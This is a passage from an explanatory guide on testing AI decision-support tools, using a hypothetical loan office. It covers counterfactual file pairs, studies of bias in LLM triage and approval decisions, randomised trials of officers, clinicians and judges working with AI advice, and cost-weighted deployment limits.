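| No unpaid earlier loan | Ledger shows a missed final instalment | Ledger shows an earlier loan repaid in full |

The starting file has to meet every condition for approval, or fail only the one that the edit fixes. If an applicant would already be refused because they owe money on an earlier loan, raising their income above the limit shouldn't change the decision.

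Most pairs should lie close to a threshold. A tool that only roughly separates small amounts from large ones could pass a pair that goes from $1,000 to $5,000. Going from $1,950 to $2,050 shows whether it applies the actual limit. A few widely spaced pairs are still worth including, since failing one is more alarming.

Changing one fact in a file often requires changing others. If the income on the form goes up, the income on the payslips and bank statements must rise too, or the tool may react to the contradiction instead of the income. Before anyone runs the tool, someone who knows the rules should check that each altered file is realistic and confirm what the recommendation ought to be. Gardner and colleagues also advise writing the edits without looking at a model's answers, because otherwise the test becomes biased towards that model's particular mistakes. They found that, for many of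 their datasets, one person could produce roughly 1,000 good test examples in about a week. Loan files contain more documents, so the office should expect fewer examples in that time.

Some effects appear only when two facts occur together, so an evaluator should also test every combination of several factors. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, made 12 versions of each record in a set of real emergency-department records, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and asked models to rate urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, rated Asian women 0.45 levels more urgent than Asian men on average, but white women only 0.10 levels more urgent than white men. A test that varied sex only in white patients' records would have found only the smaller difference.

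The number of copies doubles with each two-way factor. Four factors need 16 copies of every file and nine need 512, so drawing combinations at random is more practical when there are many factors. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, randomly combined nine attributes of imaginary immigrants to make 10,000 pairs of profiles, then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which person in each pair to admit. GPT-4 almost always rejected immigrants who had once entered the country without permission, while respondents in an earlier survey were only 28.7% less likely to choose them. Random combinations also need a realism check, since some will describe people who could hardly exist.

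### Counting by pairs

Suppose the office makes 400 pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name. One name in each pair is common in group A and the other in group B.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same recommendation for both names | 370 |
| Approval only with the group A name | 22 |
| Approval only with the group B name | 8 |

If the tool treated the two sets of names alike, each of the 30 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction, is

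p = 2 × [C(30, 22) + C(30, 23) + … + C(30, 30)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.016

where C(30, 22) is the number of ways to choose 22 flips out of 30. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The net effect is 14 fewer approvals out of 400 for group B, or 3.5 percentage points.

An evaluator who compared only the totals would probably miss this. If the tool approved 60% of files with group A names and 56.5% with group B names in two separate sets of 400 applicants, the gap would be about one standard error, which could easily be due to chance. In the paired test, the same gap is about 2.6 standard errors, because the two files in each pair are otherwise identical.

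The total number of flips matters too. A split of 15 to 15 would give no evidence of bias against either group, but 30 recommendations would still have changed with the name. If 3% of recommendations change on a rerun, as in the earlier example, about 12 of those 30 changes would be ordinary variation. That variation should go both ways about equally, so it doesn't explain a lopsided split.

The more factors an office tests, the more likely one of them is to look significant by chance. One simple correction is to divide the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests the threshold is 0.005, and the result above would no longer be significant. The office should therefore decide beforehand which comparisons it cares about most.

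Pairs with a decisive change give a minimum error rate. Suppose 400 pairs each have one applicant on either side of the income limit, and the tool gives both applicants the same recommendation in 48 of them. One recommendation in each of those 48 pairs must be wrong, so the tool made at least 48 errors on 800 files, or 6%. It may have made more, because in some of the other 352 pairs it may have refused the eligible applicant and approved the ineligible one.

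Gardner and colleagues use a stricter score, which gives a model credit only if it is right on every version in a set. If a tool is right on 90% of individual files and its errors are independent, it gets all four versions in a set right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The low score is appropriate because a tool that applies the rules should rarely fail on one version of a file and succeed on the next.

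### Sixteen copies of each patient

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used crossed copies to test ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. It gives people health guidance, including how urgently to see a doctor. The researchers wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as test results.

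Each vignette had 16 versions, covering every combination of four facts that shouldn't affect urgency. The patient was a man or a woman, and either Black or of unstated race. Some versions mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, and some mentioned an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each of the 960 prompts, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians had independently set the right levels from clinical guidelines, with very high agreement (a kappa of 0.90). Half of the vignettes had one right level, and half were borderline cases where two neighbouring levels were acceptable.

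On the borderline vignettes, the researchers counted how often an answer shifted from the one for the baseline patient.

| Fact | Shifts without it | Shifts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Family or friends played down the symptoms | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Obstacle to getting care | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| Patient described as Black | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Patient is a woman | 7.5% | 9.2% |

Only the first effect was statistically significant after Ramaswamy and colleagues corrected for testing eight hypotheses. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, so the comments from family and friends made answers less stable without clearly moving them in one direction. On vignettes with a single right answer, the comments had no significant effect on how often ChatGPT Health recommended too little care.

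The study found no racial bias in ChatGPT Health, but its data don't rule out a large one. Among the more serious cases with one right answer, ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 19 of the 112 copies that described the patient as Black and 16 of the 112 that didn't. The data are compatible with odds of this error for Black patients anywhere from half to more than seven times those for other patients. The researchers told the journal that the range is wide because there were so few errors, and that it doesn't demonstrate equity.

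The finding that drew most attention was that ChatGPT Health gave too low a level in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%). But all 64 answers concerned two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 errors were on asthma. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that because the variations rarely changed the answer, the researchers hadn't really tested the system 960 times. Altered copies are good for measuring the effect of an irrelevant fact, but they don't add new kinds of cases. If the loan office tested 16 copies of each of 25 files, its 400 results would cover only 25 applicants' circumstances.

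Adding test results also changed how often a safety feature, a banner offering a crisis helpline, appeared. The change went in opposite directions in different cases, so an average could hide it. In one case involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 copies without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results added. In another, it appeared in 7 of 16 copies without the results and in all 16 with them.

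Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the 51.6% depends heavily on making the model choose a letter from A to D. They gave five models the same asthma case 25 times with the forced choice and 25 times with a free-text answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 16% of forced choices, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but all three recommended it every time in free text. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region, so their results don't show whether the format explains its errors.

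This objection is a serious problem for the headline error rate, but it matters less for comparisons between copies, since all 16 had the same format. The effect of irrelevant facts can still differ between models. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original 16 copies of each emergency, without test results, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 asthma copies and 9 of 16 diabetes copies, and its answers varied most when family or friends had played down the symptoms.

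### Counterfactual fragility in clinical models

In another paper titled *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi tried both kinds of altered case on six language models, most of them small or older. They used 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

Each model made the decisive change to the case itself. After answering a question, the model received a different option as its target and had to make the smallest realistic clinical change that would make that option correct. It then answered the altered question. In one successful alteration, the original patient weighed 50 kg and needed 1,500 units of a blood thinner. The target was 3,000 units, so the model doubled the patient's weight.

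Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In 57.3% of the failures, the model made a plausible change but still gave its original answer. In another 26.0%, it changed more than necessary. Purkayastha and colleagues call this weakness counterfactual fragility. Accuracy did not reliably predict it. MedGemma 27B answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly and made valid changes 63.3% of the time, while a DeepSeek model with similar accuracy (81.6%) made valid changes only 10.0% of the time.

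The task was harder than applying a rule to a finished file, and some of the failures may be due to the test's design. The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and there may be no small change that turns a case of one disease into a case of the other. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, judged whether the change was plausible in 837 of the 900 attempts, including some of its own, and no clinician checked its judgments. The results show that a model can answer exam questions well and still be poor at this task, but not how often it would miss a decisive fact that somebody else had changed.

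For the irrelevant change, the researchers put a sentence in front of each question describing the patient as a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The answer differed from the one without the sentence in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. (The rates given for individual models average 36%, so they must use a different denominator.)

That 20.3% is probably too high as an estimate of the effect of race and sex. The software inserted an age of 45 when it didn't find one in the usual place, so one question introduced a 45-year-old white male and then described a 25-year-old woman coming to the physician. Some answers may have changed because the question no longer made sense. The researchers also ran the models at a setting that makes their output vary, and didn't subtract the changes that rerunning the same question would have produced.

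### When the tool can see past decisions

A counterfactual case can also show whether a tool is applying the rules or copying earlier answers. Some tools look up similar past cases and add them to the prompt along with the decisions people made. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed those decisions and the facts of the past cases separately.

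Researchers paraphrased nine public policies on matters such as refunds and warranties, and wrote requests under them. They kept 65 requests that were close calls for the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which approved each in 25% to 75% of runs. For each request, they then wrote near-identical past cases, changing a few facts so that the policy clearly called for either approval or denial. The model saw three of these past cases at a time.

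In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. With no past cases in the prompt, DeepSeek approved it in three of six runs. The researchers then added three similar cases that should have been denied on their facts. DeepSeek never approved the request when those cases were shown as denied, and approved it every time when the same cases were shown as approved.

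Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek's approval rates were as follows.

| Decision attached to the past cases | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denial | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the attached decisions from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 33.6 points in the first column and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. The requests, the policies and the facts of the past cases stayed the same.

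Telling the model to ignore past decisions did not eliminate the effect. In a separate run, telling it that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions at all reduced the effect only to 29.1 points.

The middle row shows a different effect. When past cases had no decisions attached, those that deserved approval made the model less likely to approve the new request. Ten minutes of hot water seems like a minor inconvenience next to having no water at all. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may be responding to what the new request lacks compared with the stronger cases, or the stronger cases may raise its standard for approval. Their data don't show which explanation is right.

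They repeated the test on six other models.

| Model | Effect of changing attached decisions to approval | Effect of changing facts to ones that call for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 points | −22.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not significant) | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not significant) | −12.8 |
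| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not significant) | −27.2 |

The largest model in each family, Opus and Sol, showed no sign of following the past decisions, but the facts of the past cases still influenced both. An average effect near zero can also result from opposite changes that offset each other. With a second set of past cases, attaching approvals raised Opus's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20.

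These results matter for any tool that scores well on an archive it can access during the test. Suppose the loan office's tool retrieves the three most similar past files, and its agreement with the record rises from 90% to 95%. The files may have helped it interpret the rules, or it may have copied their decisions. The office can check by rerunning the test with the decisions removed from the retrieved files, and again with them reversed. If agreement falls to 91% with the decisions removed and 80% with them reversed, the tool was mostly copying.

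Copying also spreads mistakes. If officers have often misread two-weekly payslips, a tool given a new file with such a payslip will retrieve their wrongful refusals and, if it follows them, refuse again. In the retrieval part of the study, reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.9 percentage points towards the reversed decisions. Yao and colleagues detected no such shift for Opus or Sol.

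The office should make sure that the tool can't retrieve the file under test or any near-copy of it. When DeepSeek could retrieve the near-copies written for each request, changing all the retrieved decisions from denial to approval moved its approval rate by 71.0 points. Without those near-copies, the same change moved it by 25.1 points.

A tool that ignores past decisions may still do better without retrieving past cases. Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests using only the written policy, which produced a clear answer for 39. Adding retrieved cases with the correct decisions attached lowered Opus's agreement with those answers by 19.7 points and Sol's by 15.4. The loan office should therefore test its tool both with and without retrieved files, and compare the results with decisions made by people who haven't seen the past ones.

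These effects may not be the same size in a real office. The researchers chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek and wrote past cases that closely resembled them, while many archives contain nothing so similar. When DeepSeek was given cases written for a different request under the same policy, the effect of the attached decisions fell to 6.3 points and was no longer clearly different from zero. The effects are therefore a greater concern for an office with a repetitive caseload, where past cases are more likely to resemble new ones.

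### Why the office has to run the pairs itself

Asking the tool what would have changed its recommendation is quicker than testing altered cases, but it doesn't work well. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) shows why. The researchers gave seven models simple prediction tasks with two to four facts, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns more than $50,000 a year. With so few facts, they could run every combination and map exactly where each model's answer changed.

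The researchers then asked the models to alter a case so that their own prediction would change. The models nearly always managed this, but with far bigger changes than necessary. To get its prediction for a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, their success rate fell from 97% to 36%.

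An AI decision-support tool could give a confident but wrong answer to a loan applicant who asks how close they came to approval. The loan office can find the income at which the tool's decision changes by running copies of the file through it, changing only the income. If that income isn't the legal limit, the office has also found an error.

The office also cannot count on the tool to flag an unrealistic file. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took questions based on clinical trials and replaced the real treatments with made-up words, unrelated medicines, household objects and poisons. The nine models they tested mostly accepted the altered evidence at face value. Even when told to be sceptical, no model answered "uncertain" much more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones (the largest increase was under 13 percentage points).

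If an altered file describes an impossible case, a change in the model's output is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. People have to catch such files, and one way to check their work is to mix altered files with real ones and ask officers to tell them apart. If officers can do so easily, the edits need more work. Even a realistic set covers only some of the possible changes, so, as Gardner and colleagues note, it can reveal errors in a model's decision boundary but can't confirm that the boundary is correct everywhere.

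### What changing a name can show

The name test is modeled on audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ in a sign of race, such as the applicant's name. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes these studies as widely considered the gold standard for detecting discrimination. Similar reasoning appears in a US employment case quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), where the central question was whether the employer would have treated an otherwise identical employee of a different race the same way.

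Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. In her view, the concept of discrimination both describes an action and condemns it. To recognise discrimination, people need an account of the social practices that make up racial categories and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories. Measuring the effect of a swapped label provides neither. Her objection goes further than the common practical one, that nobody can change a person's race and hold everything else about them fixed.

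Changing a name to suggest a different race can also change what it suggests about religion, social class, age or how recently a family immigrated. If one name in a pair sounds Black and working-class, the other sounds white and wealthy, and the tool's output changes between them, the test doesn't show whether race or class caused the change. Using many names for each group, matched as far as possible on class and age, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

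*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes two replies from social scientists. The first is that these experiments change how the decision-maker perceives a person's race, which is possible even though changing the person's race is not. The second treats race as a cluster of components, some of which researchers can vary separately. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) object to the first reply and to the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with the legal idea of disparate treatment.

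A third approach divides the effect of race into paths and counts only those that people consider unfair. For a lender, one path might run directly from a name to a refusal and another through income. A second Phenomenal World article (2019) suggests that this might in theory meet some of Kohler-Hausmann's demands. Someone still has to decide which paths are fair, because that can't be determined from the data.

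The loan office can use the name test without settling this dispute. Its rules don't mention names or anything else a name might suggest. If changing the name changes the recommendation more often than rerunning the same application does, the tool isn't following those rules, whether it is responding to race, class or some odd association with one surname. The office can report that finding without claiming to have isolated the effect of race.

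A clean result proves less, because a tool that ignores names can still respond to an address or a place of birth. The admissions program at St George's used place of birth as well as names, and the name test of the Los Angeles court tool didn't vary addresses or spending patterns. The office can also make pairs for those facts, but pairs derived from the rules can't show that a rule is unfair. If the office accepts only payslips as proof of income, the tool could handle every pair correctly and still refuse everyone who works for cash, however low their income is.

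## Testing the person and the tool together

An officer makes the final decision on each loan, so the office also has to test how good decisions are when officers use the tool. It can't predict this from the tool's accuracy alone, because the result depends on which recommendations the officers follow. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithmic advice in courts, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who received an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. People can also improve with a tool that is less accurate than they are, as the discerning loan officers did in the earlier example.

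### Designing the trial

A trial at the loan office could have six steps:

1. Take closed files for which blind reviewers have already settled the correct decision.
2. Run the tool on all of them, to get its accuracy without an officer.
3. Select files so that the tool is wrong on a stated share, such as 20%, using mistakes it really made.
4. Assign officers at random to work with the tool or without it.
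5. Have the officers with the tool record a decision before they see the recommendation, and a final decision afterwards.
6. Score every decision against the blind reviewers' answers.

The third step is needed because good tools make few errors. If the tool is wrong on 5% of files, a trial of 200 files would contain only ten wrong recommendations, too few to learn how officers respond to them.

Random assignment, which the Los Angeles trial with law students also used, keeps the keenest officers from all ending up in the group with the tool. The office could instead have every officer decide some files with the tool and some without. That takes fewer officers, but what they learn from the recommendations may affect how they decide the files without them. Either way, the number of officers matters as well as the number of files. Six officers deciding 100 files each would show less about how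 officers in general respond than 60 officers deciding ten each.

Without a first decision, nobody can tell an officer who followed the tool from one who already agreed with it. But asking for one may change the result, because people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it. If officers will normally see the recommendation as soon as they open a file, the trial needs a third group that works that way. People also change their minds on a second look, so the officers without the tool should get one too.

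### Two teams with the same agreement rate

Three measures describe what officers do with the advice:

- Wrong advice followed is the share of files on which the officer switched to the tool's answer, out of those where the officer was right at first and the tool was wrong.
- Right advice rejected is the share on which the officer kept their own answer, out of those where the officer was wrong at first and the tool was right.
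- Net change in accuracy is the accuracy of the final decisions minus that of the first ones.

Suppose two teams decide the same 200 files, and the tool is right on 160 of them. Before seeing any advice, both teams are right on 170 files, of which the tool got 135 right and 35 wrong. Each team then switches to the tool's answer on 24 files.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 82% | 82% |
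| Wrong advice followed | 7 of 35 (20%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Right advice rejected | 8 of 25 (32%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Accuracy before advice | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 90% | 83% |
| Net change | +5 points | −2 points |

Team A's final decisions are more accurate than both its first decisions and the tool's advice, which is right 80% of the time. Team B accepts 40% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so its officers show no ability to tell right advice from wrong. Even with 40 planted errors, the difference between 7 and 14 out of 35 is slightly less than two standard errors, so a real office would want more files before concluding that one team was more discerning.

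The net change also depends on how many errors the trial includes. For Team B, the advice raised accuracy by 6.25 points on files where the tool was right (10 of 160) and lowered it by 35 points where the tool was wrong (14 of 40). If the tool is wrong on only 5% of files in ordinary use, the expected change is

0.95 × 6.25 − 0.05 × 35 = +4.2 points

The tool would therefore help Team B in ordinary use, although it did harm in the trial. It would become harmful at an error rate of about 15%. An evaluator should report the two effects separately so that others can recalculate the total for a different error rate. The calculation assumes that officers would treat the advice the same way if errors were rarer. They might well check it less, as people did with highly accurate tools in the research that Lyell and Coiera reviewed, so the estimate of 4.2 points is probably optimistic.

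### Influence in four medical studies

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) applied measures of this kind to four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions by their count. In each study, the clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's advice and then gave a final answer. The AI systems were right 70% to 80% of the time. Campagner and colleagues sorted the decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right or wrong, and built their measures from the number of decisions in each pattern.

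| | X-ray | MRI | ECG | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 72% | 71% | 79% | 81% |
| Share of those agreements that were wrong | 4% | 9% | 27% | 11% |
| Answers changed after the advice | 24% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Odds of error before advice divided by odds after | 2.00 | 1.06 | 1.61 | 1.21 |

Agreement was almost the same in the X-ray and MRI studies, but the odds of an error halved in the X-ray study and hardly changed in the MRI study. The MRI radiologists were already about as accurate as the AI. They seldom followed wrong advice, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept their own answer. In the ECG study, agreement was high, but more than a quarter of it consisted of shared errors.

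The X-ray result is uncertain because it comes from seven orthopaedists who looked at 12 images each. The study also shows a problem with "appropriate influence", one of the more elaborate measures, which is meant to show whether people rely on advice more sensibly than they would by chance. It was −0.22 in this study, where accuracy improved most. A likely reason is that clinicians who are right at first and get correct advice can score only by becoming more confident, so an expert who was already sure scores nothing. An office is better off with counts that its managers can check by hand.

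### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Because researchers can't plant errors in real court cases and no panel can say for certain how a defendant would have behaved, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used outcomes. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether to release the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to impose cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), every case over a 30-month period received a score, but the judge saw it only in randomly selected cases.

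In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. They count two kinds of error: releasing someone who then commits a new crime, which shows up in the record, and imposing bail on someone who would have committed no crime if released, which nobody can observe.

Random assignment gets around this. Apart from chance differences, the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released is the same whether or not the judge sees the score. Each of those people either gets a correct release or needless bail:

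correct releases + needless bail = people who would commit no new crime if released

Since both groups contain the same number of people who didn't need bail, any rise in correct releases means an equal fall in needless bail. The same reasoning works for loans. Suppose officers without the tool handle 1,000 random applications and make 720 loans that borrowers repay and 80 that they don't. Officers with the tool handle another 1,000 and make 740 loans that borrowers repay and 60 that they don't. The officers with the tool must have refused about 20 fewer people who would have repaid, even though nobody knows how many such people there were. They also made 20 fewer loans that went unpaid, so they made about 40 fewer mistakes in total.

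The method requires that defendants don't know whether the judge saw the score, because knowing could affect their behaviour directly. It also requires that scores in earlier cases don't influence the judge in later ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how biases in judges' responses can affect a trial's estimate.

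In the paper's 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues give counts from which these percentages follow:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Decisions to impose cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the score raised agreement by 5.6 points (standard error 2.0), which is unlikely to be due to chance. But it did not significantly change either kind of error, whether the outcome was a new crime, a new violent crime or a missed court date.

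No group of cases tested the score alone, because a judge had to make every decision. The data still limit how well the score alone could have done. In the group without the score, the judge and the recommendation differed on 284 cases. In 195 of them, the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, so the outcome of release is known. It is unknown only in the other 89, where the judge imposed bail and the score recommended release. The group with the score reduces this uncertainty further, because the judge released more of the people for whom the score recommended release.

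Following the score every time would have led to significantly more needless bail. For new crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge alone is preferable if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. They also gave the facts behind the score to Llama 3, an older open language model, and it too recommended needless bail more often than the judge imposed it.

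These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. Their definition of an error is also incomplete, because it treats bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released, even if bail would not have prevented the crime. Some people pay bail and go free. *Triage Score* (2026) compares the same three arrangements (judge alone, judge with score, score alone) using a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah.

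### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform with a tool when it does well, moderately well and badly. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes their largest study, in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases. They worked with no AI, a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

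In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they were more concerned about patients heading for an emergency than about other patients. With the most accurate AI predictions, they did 53% to 67% better than without AI. With the most misleading ones, they did 96% to 120% worse. A fall of 100% would mean that their ratings no longer separated the two groups, and a larger fall would mean that they were more concerned about the patients who weren't heading for an emergency.

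Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have suggested that they would work well together, since the algorithm did poorly on some cases that the nurses found easy. But the nurses also got those easy cases wrong when they were shown misleading predictions. Rayo told the university that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". The notes made little difference when a prediction was also on the screen.

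The figures describe the best and worst predictions, so they are a poor guide to the average effect on a ward. Most participants were undergraduates, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. The researchers write that years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI mistake, whereas experience clearly helped the radiologists in the mammography experiment. The loan office should therefore include both new and senior officers in its trial. It should also report results separately for files on which the tool is clearly right, borderline and badly wrong. Morey and his colleagues acknowledge that such tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm.

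### Hiding doubtful predictions

Hiding recommendations that are likely to be wrong could reduce the harm that wrong advice does. The loan office might hide a recommendation when two wordings of its prompt produce different ones. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that a person who gets no recommendation will decide as if the tool didn't exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients.

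The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see either all of the AI's predictions or only some. For the group that saw only some, the system hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that they understood the message was not a prediction either way.

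These are the results for the conditions where the system would hide its prediction:

| | No AI | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy and removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments. But clinicians still missed far more needed treatments than they did without AI, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. The pattern was similar for diagnoses. Some clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, or the predictions still visible may have drawn their attention away from other conditions. For breathing failure, a missed treatment can be more dangerous than an unneeded one, so the small gain in overall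 accuracy doesn't show that hiding predictions is safer than showing them.

Missed treatments rose by only two points among clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before, compared with 13 points among the rest. Training might reduce the problem, but the clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians. The comparison with no AI is somewhat less reliable than the comparison between the two AI groups, because every clinician did the cases without AI first and may have been fresher then. The hiding mechanism was also unrealistically good because it used the known diagnoses to identify wrong predictions, which no system can do with a new patient.

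An office that plans to withhold some recommendations has to include cases with withheld recommendations in its trial. It could also compare different messages for those cases, such as "no recommendation" and "two checks disagreed, please assess this file in full".

### Objections to these trials

Work in a trial differs from real work. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a $50 gift card for an online survey of about 20 minutes, and they note that clinicians in a hospital may feel more pressure to be accurate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews earlier field studies, most of which found smaller effects than analyses of the models alone would predict. Virginia's risk scores for sentencing, for example, did not bring the gains in public safety that their designers expected, and the Dane County trial fits the same pattern.

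A trial on closed files is therefore better at revealing how a tool can cause mistakes than at estimating how many it will cause. To estimate the number, the office needs a live pilot that randomly selects which files come with a recommendation. It still needs the trial on closed files because it can't deliberately give officers wrong advice about real applicants.

Planted errors can distort officers' behaviour in two ways. If there are too many, officers may notice that the tool is unreliable and stop trusting it. In the study of hidden predictions, half of the cases with AI included at least one prediction that was probably harmful. Recalculating the results for a lower error rate corrects the total but can't show how officers would have behaved if they had trusted the tool more. If the errors are too obvious, officers will catch more of them than they would in practice. Using the tool's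 own past mistakes helps, because invented errors are likely to be crude, like an impossible income, whereas spotting the tool's real errors may require knowledge of the rules.

People who know they are being watched may also check more carefully than usual, which would make a trial underestimate automation bias. The office could reduce this effect by mixing closed files into the ordinary queue over several months. It should tell officers beforehand that it will do this, but not which files are closed, and make sure no decision on a closed file reaches an applicant.

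A deeper objection to measures of reliance is that they require someone to know which advice was right. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* points out that in fields like admissions there may be no right answer. Its experiment keeps the application and the reviewer the same and varies which of two equally defensible algorithmic assessments the reviewer sees. The loan office could run a similar test on its close calls by showing half of the officers a recommendation to approve and the other half a recommendation to refuse. If 70% of the first group approve and 40% of the second, the tool's answer changes the result for about 30% of these applicants, whichever answer is right.

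Where there is a correct answer, reliance still matters less than the accuracy of the final decisions. The Dane County analysis doesn't require data on whether the judge followed the score in any particular case. An office that set a target for reliance could train officers to accept more advice without improving any decisions. An office should judge the tool first by the net change in each kind of error, then use the rates of wrong advice followed and right advice rejected to find the cause. If officers follow too much wrong advice, the recommendations may need to be easier to check, and if they reject too much right advice, they may need to see where the tool has been more reliable than they are.

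## Deciding on deployment and keeping the evidence sound

The results of the loan office's different kinds of test don't add up to a single score, so the office has to decide how bad each result would need to be to stop or restrict the launch. It should set these limits before anyone runs the tests, because people who have spent months on a tool can usually find reasons to accept whatever error rate it has.

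### Setting limits by the cost of errors

A wrongful refusal can leave a family without heating. A wrongful approval lends money from a limited fund to someone who doesn't qualify, though most of these borrowers will repay. Suppose the managers assign three harm points to a wrongful refusal and one to a wrongful approval.

A wrongful refusal counts as three points of harm and a wrongful approval as one. Officers working alone make 100 errors on 1,000 files, 40 wrongful refusals and 60 wrongful approvals, for a total of 3 × 40 + 60 = 180 points. With one version of the tool they make only 85 errors, but 60 are wrongful refusals, so the harm rises to 3 × 60 + 25 = 205 points.

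The ratio of three is a value judgement that no test can supply, but the office can check how much its decision depends on it. If a wrongful refusal counts as *r* points, the total harm is 40*r* + 60 without the tool and 60*r* + 25 with it. The tool does less harm only if *r* is below 1.75, so managers who disagree about whether the ratio should be two or four would still agree that the tool does more harm.

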